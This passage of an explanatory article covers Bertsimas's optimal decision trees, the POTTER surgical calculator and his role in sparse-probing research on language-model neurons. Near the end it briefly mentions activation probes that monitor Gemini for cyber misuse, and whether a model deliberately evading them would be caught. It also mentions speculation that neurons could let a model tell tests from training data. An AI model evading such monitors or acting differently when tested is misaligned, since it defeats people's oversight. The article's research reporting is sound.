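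The 2017 evidence was weaker than these averages suggest. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that most of the analysis used either datasets of only 100 cases or trees at most two questions deep. On larger problems, the solver ran out of time before proving it had found the best tree. Some of the "optimal" trees may not have been optimal, so several of the 2017 paper's claims were left uncertain.

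Van der Linden and colleagues supported the main claim with a better test, which used 180 datasets to compare CART with trees that really were optimal. The optimal trees were on average 1.3 points more accurate when both methods were limited to three questions in a row, and 1.0 point more accurate with four. Nearly all of the benefit came from datasets with more than 250 cases. They also found that, contrary to an old worry, optimal trees don't fit the noise in their training data more than greedy ones do if the user tunes the size of the tree.

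When allowed to grow freely, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees, though not significantly so, and its trees were far larger. On one dataset about electricity, with 10,000 training cases, the two methods were about equally accurate, but CART's tree had more than a hundred endpoints and the optimal tree had eight. Optimal trees therefore mainly help people who have to read the tree, while someone who only wants accuracy could use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees.

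The team found these trees with dynamic programming, a different method from Bertsimas and Dunn's. Once a question has split the cases into two groups, the best questions for one group don't depend on the other, so dynamic programming can solve each group separately and reuse the answer whenever the same group comes up again. A general integer solver doesn't use this structure. Dynamic programming makes it practical to find trees four questions deep for 100,000 cases and about 250 yes-or-no inputs.

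Researchers have kept making the search faster. Among methods published in 2025, SPLIT optimizes the top of the tree and fills in the lower levels greedily, and ConTree handles numerical inputs directly. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) merge cases that look identical on the inputs under consideration, which made a leading dynamic programming method up to 121 times faster in tests on five datasets. Bertsimas and Dunn helped start this line of research, but most of the recent speedups have come from other groups and other techniques.

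### A calculator for surgeons

The best-documented medical use of the trees is POTTER, a calculator that estimates the risks of emergency surgery. Bertsimas and Dunn published it in 2018 with surgeons George Velmahos and Haytham Kaafarani. They trained it on the 2007 to 2013 records of nearly 400,000 emergency surgery patients from a US national database. It predicts death within 30 days, complications overall and 18 specific complications.

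Surgeons use POTTER as a phone app. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains that each answer determines the next question, so a fact about a patient can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another. Traditional risk scores usually add up a fixed number of points for each factor. On the US data, POTTER scored 0.92 for predicting death, on the same scale as the lung cancer models. That means it gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor 92% of the time.

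Ribeiro, Smaniotto and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of POTTER outside the United States, at a hospital in Sorocaba, Brazil. In *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator*, they followed 194 patients, including 25 with injuries, a group the calculator was not designed for. POTTER scored 0.89 for deaths and 0.86 for complications. These scores are encouraging for a different country, but only 20 patients died, so the true score for deaths could plausibly lie between 0.79 and 0.98. Kaafarani, one of POTTER's creators, co-wrote the study.

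Ribeiro and colleagues argued that the result confirmed POTTER was better than an older score, which had reached 0.84 in another study. But that study had different patients, and 0.84 is well within the margin of error of the Brazilian result, so the comparison is weak evidence that POTTER is better. The researchers also didn't test whether patients do better when surgeons use the calculator, leaving that to later studies.

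POTTER is also much less readable than the small trees in the research papers. Twick, Zahavi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models*, called it a great advance but noted that its trees have hundreds of branching points and can be dozens of questions deep. They added that random forests still predict better. Twick worked for Caresyntax, a surgical data company, and the paper presented rival models, but the point about size is fair. A surgeon can trace the questions that led to one patient's risk estimate, but nobody can take in the whole tree. The 2017 method almost certainly couldn't have proved such deep trees optimal for so many patients.

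### The price of interpretability

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019), whose title echoes Bertsimas's earlier work on robustness, examines what makes a model readable. It starts from how a person explains a model, one step at a time. A step might add an input to a formula or a question to a decision tree. The simplest measure of a model's complexity is the number of steps needed to build it, which is the number of inputs in a formula or questions in a tree.

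They argue that counting steps is not enough, because the intermediate models should make sense too. In their example, a formula predicts a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both measurements put on a common scale. The minus sign is puzzling because heavier children are usually older. It appears because height and weight rise together, and weight only corrects the estimate based on height.

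The order of explanation therefore matters. With no inputs, the average squared error is 2.04. Starting with height lowers it to 1.13, and adding weight lowers it to 0.25. Starting with weight raises it to 4.74, and adding height then lowers it to 0.25. Both explanations take two steps and end at the same formula, but the first is easier to believe. Bertsimas and colleagues propose measures that also account for the error at each step, and they rate a model by its best explanation.

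The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by requiring a model to be easy enough to explain. To find it, Bertsimas and his coauthors compute the most accurate model at each level of difficulty and compare the results. The price depends on the data, the type of model, the chosen measure and an assumption about how people understand models. The height and weight example makes that assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

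Bertsimas accepts that a readable model can be less accurate, but he treats the loss as something to measure in each case. A stricter limit on complexity can never reduce the lowest possible error on the data used to build a model. On new cases, the simpler model may lose no accuracy, because a complicated one may have learned noise. Vidal and Ferry note that many different models often predict almost equally well, which leaves room to choose a simple one. In the lung cancer data, a model using 65 genes did as well as one using 400. In emergency surgery, random forests outperformed even trees with hundreds of branches.

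## What part did he play in interpreting language models, and what has he said about AI?

Unlike the language models behind chatbots, Bertsimas's prediction models are designed to be readable. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until the predictions are good. Nobody decides what each part should do, so researchers who want to understand the model have to examine it after training.

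Researchers trying to understand a language model can study its neurons, simple units that each produce a single number. Some seem to track a recognizable feature of the text, such as whether it is in French. Finding them means choosing a few useful inputs out of thousands, which is the same problem as best subset selection.

Bertsimas took part in this research through his doctoral student Wes Gurnee. In the winter of 2022–23 Gurnee joined MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, where the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda supervised him. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, he then finished his doctorate with Bertsimas and Max Tegmark, also of MIT, and joined the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Gurnee (2025) wrote that his thesis, which Bertsimas advised, was meant to lay the groundwork for "monitoring, controlling, and aligning future powerful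 AI systems". Aligning a system means getting it to do what people intend.

Bertsimas co-authored two papers that became chapters of the thesis. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) state that Gurnee proposed and led the research, did most of it and wrote the paper, while Nanda supervised most of the technical side. They write that Bertsimas "inspired, supported, and advised the investigation" and edited the text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) name Bertsimas and Nanda as joint senior authors, but credit Nanda with detailed feedback on the experiments and Bertsimas with supporting the project and editing.

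His clearest scientific contribution is the 2023 paper's method for finding the best classifier that uses only a few inputs. He had published the method with Jean Pauphilet and Bart Van Parys in 2021.

### How a sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a feature of a text from the numbers inside a model. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so it may show that the information is there without showing which neurons carry it. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons. Gurnee and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

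1. They labeled texts. For the phrase "social security", they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it, and 8,000 decoys ending in "social" plus a different word or a different word plus "security".
2. They ran each passage through the model and recorded the neurons' outputs on the last token. For features of a whole passage, such as its language, they averaged the outputs over the passage.
3. They chose k neurons and gave each a weight. If the outputs are a₁, …, aₖ, the probe computes w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + b and answers yes when the result is positive.
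4. They tested the probe on new text.

The third step is the hard one. A layer of the largest model they studied has 16,384 neurons. For the exact method, they first kept only the 50 whose average outputs differed most between the two kinds of passage. That still leaves about 537 million ways to choose eight. The solver had a minute for each search and often ran out of time when k was large. Even a finished search proved only that the choice was the best among those 50.

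They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect probe scores 1. With eight neurons, the exact method averaged 0.902 and took 53 seconds. Taking the eight neurons with the largest difference in averages scored 0.890 in 0.3 seconds. Ranking neurons by a probe trained with the lasso's penalty scored 0.906 in 8 seconds, though it chose from 1,024 neurons instead of 50.

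So the study could have reached much the same findings without Bertsimas's method, which was mainly useful for interpreting failures. If a probe performs poorly even with the best possible choice of neurons, a bad choice can't be the reason. Exact methods made more difference in a later chapter of Gurnee's thesis, which used them to recover the equations of physical systems from measurements. There they needed less data and identified more accurately which terms belonged in the equations.

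### "Social security" and French

The team probed for more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of people named in the text. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, released by the research group EleutherAI, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Many single neurons separated a phrase such as "social security" from its decoys almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also had high outputs for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model picked out "prime factors", among other things. When the team ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 highest outputs came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples could easily have mistaken it for a German neuron.

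A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase. Suppose three neurons each output 5 on "social security". Each also outputs up to 8 on some other phrases, but those phrases are different for each neuron, and the other two neurons stay near 0 on them. A high output from one neuron doesn't identify the phrase, but the sum of all three is 15 for "social security" and about 8 at most for anything else. The team found three real neurons in one layer that worked roughly like this, and the sum of their outputs separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words observed.

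Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons. Researchers had already shown it in toy models, and Gurnee and colleagues believed they had found the first example in the neurons of a real language model. Two-word phrases suit superposition because only one can end at each token, so two phrases that share a neuron never have to activate it at the same token.

For broader features, however, the team found single neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to French, to the programming language Go or to patent documents. To check whether a model used its French neuron, they fixed the neuron's output at zero and measured the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token. In the smallest model, loss on French text rose by 8%, while loss on other text barely changed. In the largest model, loss on French text rose by only 0.2%. The largest model has over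 40 times as many neurons, and other neurons probably carry much of the same information.

### What a probe can miss

The experiment with the French neuron is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it changes the model and measures the effect, while a probe only finds a correlation. Gurnee and colleagues wrote that probing "offers limited insight into causation" and that errors in the labeled text can easily make its results misleading.

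One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and the rest came from section headings. The random passages used as decoys contained too few headings to reveal the problem.

They also found neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Removing these neurons one at a time barely changed the model's answers to questions about those facts. Either the model had computed the fact earlier, or other neurons could do the same job.

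A search for a "falsehood" neuron failed. Probes with few neurons were bad at telling true statements from false ones, and it took about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. Even then, the researchers thought the probe was detecting an unexpected ending rather than falsehood. These results are discouraging for building a lie detector from a handful of neurons, at least in models of this size.

### Do the same neurons appear twice?

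If a neuron has a real function, training the same model again might produce another neuron with that function. The 2024 paper tested this on five versions of GPT2-medium, a small language model design that OpenAI introduced in 2019. The versions had the same design and training text but started training from different random numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through all five. They compared each neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four, using correlation, which is 1 when two outputs rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. With so many candidates, some will match fairly well by luck. The team therefore also measured the best match with random mixtures of neurons, and calculated

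excess correlation = average over the four models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a random mixture)

A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.6. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, passed. In GPT2-small, the share was 4.2%. They acknowledged that there is no principled way to choose the cutoff.

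The universal neurons were usually easy to describe. For 18 of the 26 letters, the team found a neuron whose output was highest on that letter and next highest on tokens beginning with it. Others indicated that the previous token contained a comma or that the text was medical. One neuron in the last layer made the model's prediction less certain but mostly left the ranking of possible next tokens unchanged.

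The paper concluded that single neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". The models shared a design and training text, which made the test about as favorable as possible to finding matching neurons, so the low figure is good evidence that models don't converge on one common set. It is weaker evidence about the other 99%, because a neuron may have a clear function in one model that several neurons share in another.

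### From neurons to learned features, and partly back

Many researchers had by then moved to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a model's internal numbers by adding together a few patterns from a large learned collection. It is trained to minimize

(squared error of the rebuilt numbers) + λ × (a penalty for using many patterns)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. One common penalty is the lasso's, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note that it has the same side effect of shrinking the weights. Researchers hoped that the patterns, usually called features, would match human concepts better than neurons do.

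Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as the main senior author, tested this in practice in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using either autoencoder features or the model's internal numbers directly. They also tested the probes with scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels and altered text. Having the autoencoder probes available gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions.

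One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the phrase into French. They also showed that a weak comparison can make a new method look better than it is. Autoencoder probes outperformed simple probes on 19.6% of the tasks tested when they could use the whole passage and the simple probes could use only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when the simple probes could also use the whole passage.

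Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that probing is only one use of autoencoders. Another is steering, or changing a model's internal numbers to change its answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and traced much of the disagreement about autoencoders to differences in tasks and comparison methods. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple method scored 84.5 and an autoencoder scored 42.3. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that autoencoders can beat simple methods.

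Meanwhile, researchers have regained some interest in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of a model that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They found that about 200 neurons accounted for the behavior almost completely, roughly the same number as when using autoencoder features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons because researchers measured a layer's output after it had mixed the neurons together.

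*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. On average across the 113 probing tasks, neurons did at least as well in every model tested. Transcoder features did consistently better on one kind of task, the two-word phrases from the 2023 paper. In a larger test of 1,500 phrases, the text that produced a transcoder feature's highest output contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. This strongly supports the 2023 finding that phrases are spread across neurons that also respond to many other things. Yet probes on neurons still averaged 0.988 on these phrases, so a high probe score doesn't show that a neuron is dedicated to the feature.

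In the most recent work, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons and found six that raise the chance of a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's top guess by 0.42 on average. Removing any one did almost no damage, and the same may have happened with the French neuron in the largest Pythia model. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least part of the prediction for 10.3% of new passages. These results fit the 2024 conclusion about single neurons, but they show that small groups of neurons remain useful for studying a particular model.

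Google has also added probes to its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses them to spot users who want help with cyberattacks, but does not settle whether they would work on a model that deliberately tried to evade them. Probing was an established technique before 2023, so these systems alone are not evidence of the sparse probing paper's influence.

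### His own remarks on AI

When MIT appointed him to run Open Learning, Bertsimas talked about AI as something to teach. Feijo quotes him as wanting to introduce students of all ages to "the art of the feasible in AI and its potential to revolutionize fields". He included students from every background, listing law, medicine and the arts alongside science and engineering. He was optimistic in these remarks and didn't discuss safety or regulation. On medicine, he has mainly talked publicly about the family history that led him into the field.

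The 2023 paper gives the development of safe AI systems as its primary motivation and proposes a large library of labeled texts for finding features related to bias, safety and high-stakes decisions. It also suggests that neurons that identify the source of a text could be an early component of situational awareness, because a model might use them to distinguish its training data from a test. Bertsimas is one of the paper's six authors, but Gurnee wrote it and Nanda shaped its main narrative, so these passages are poor evidence of what Bertsimas thinks about the risks of AI.
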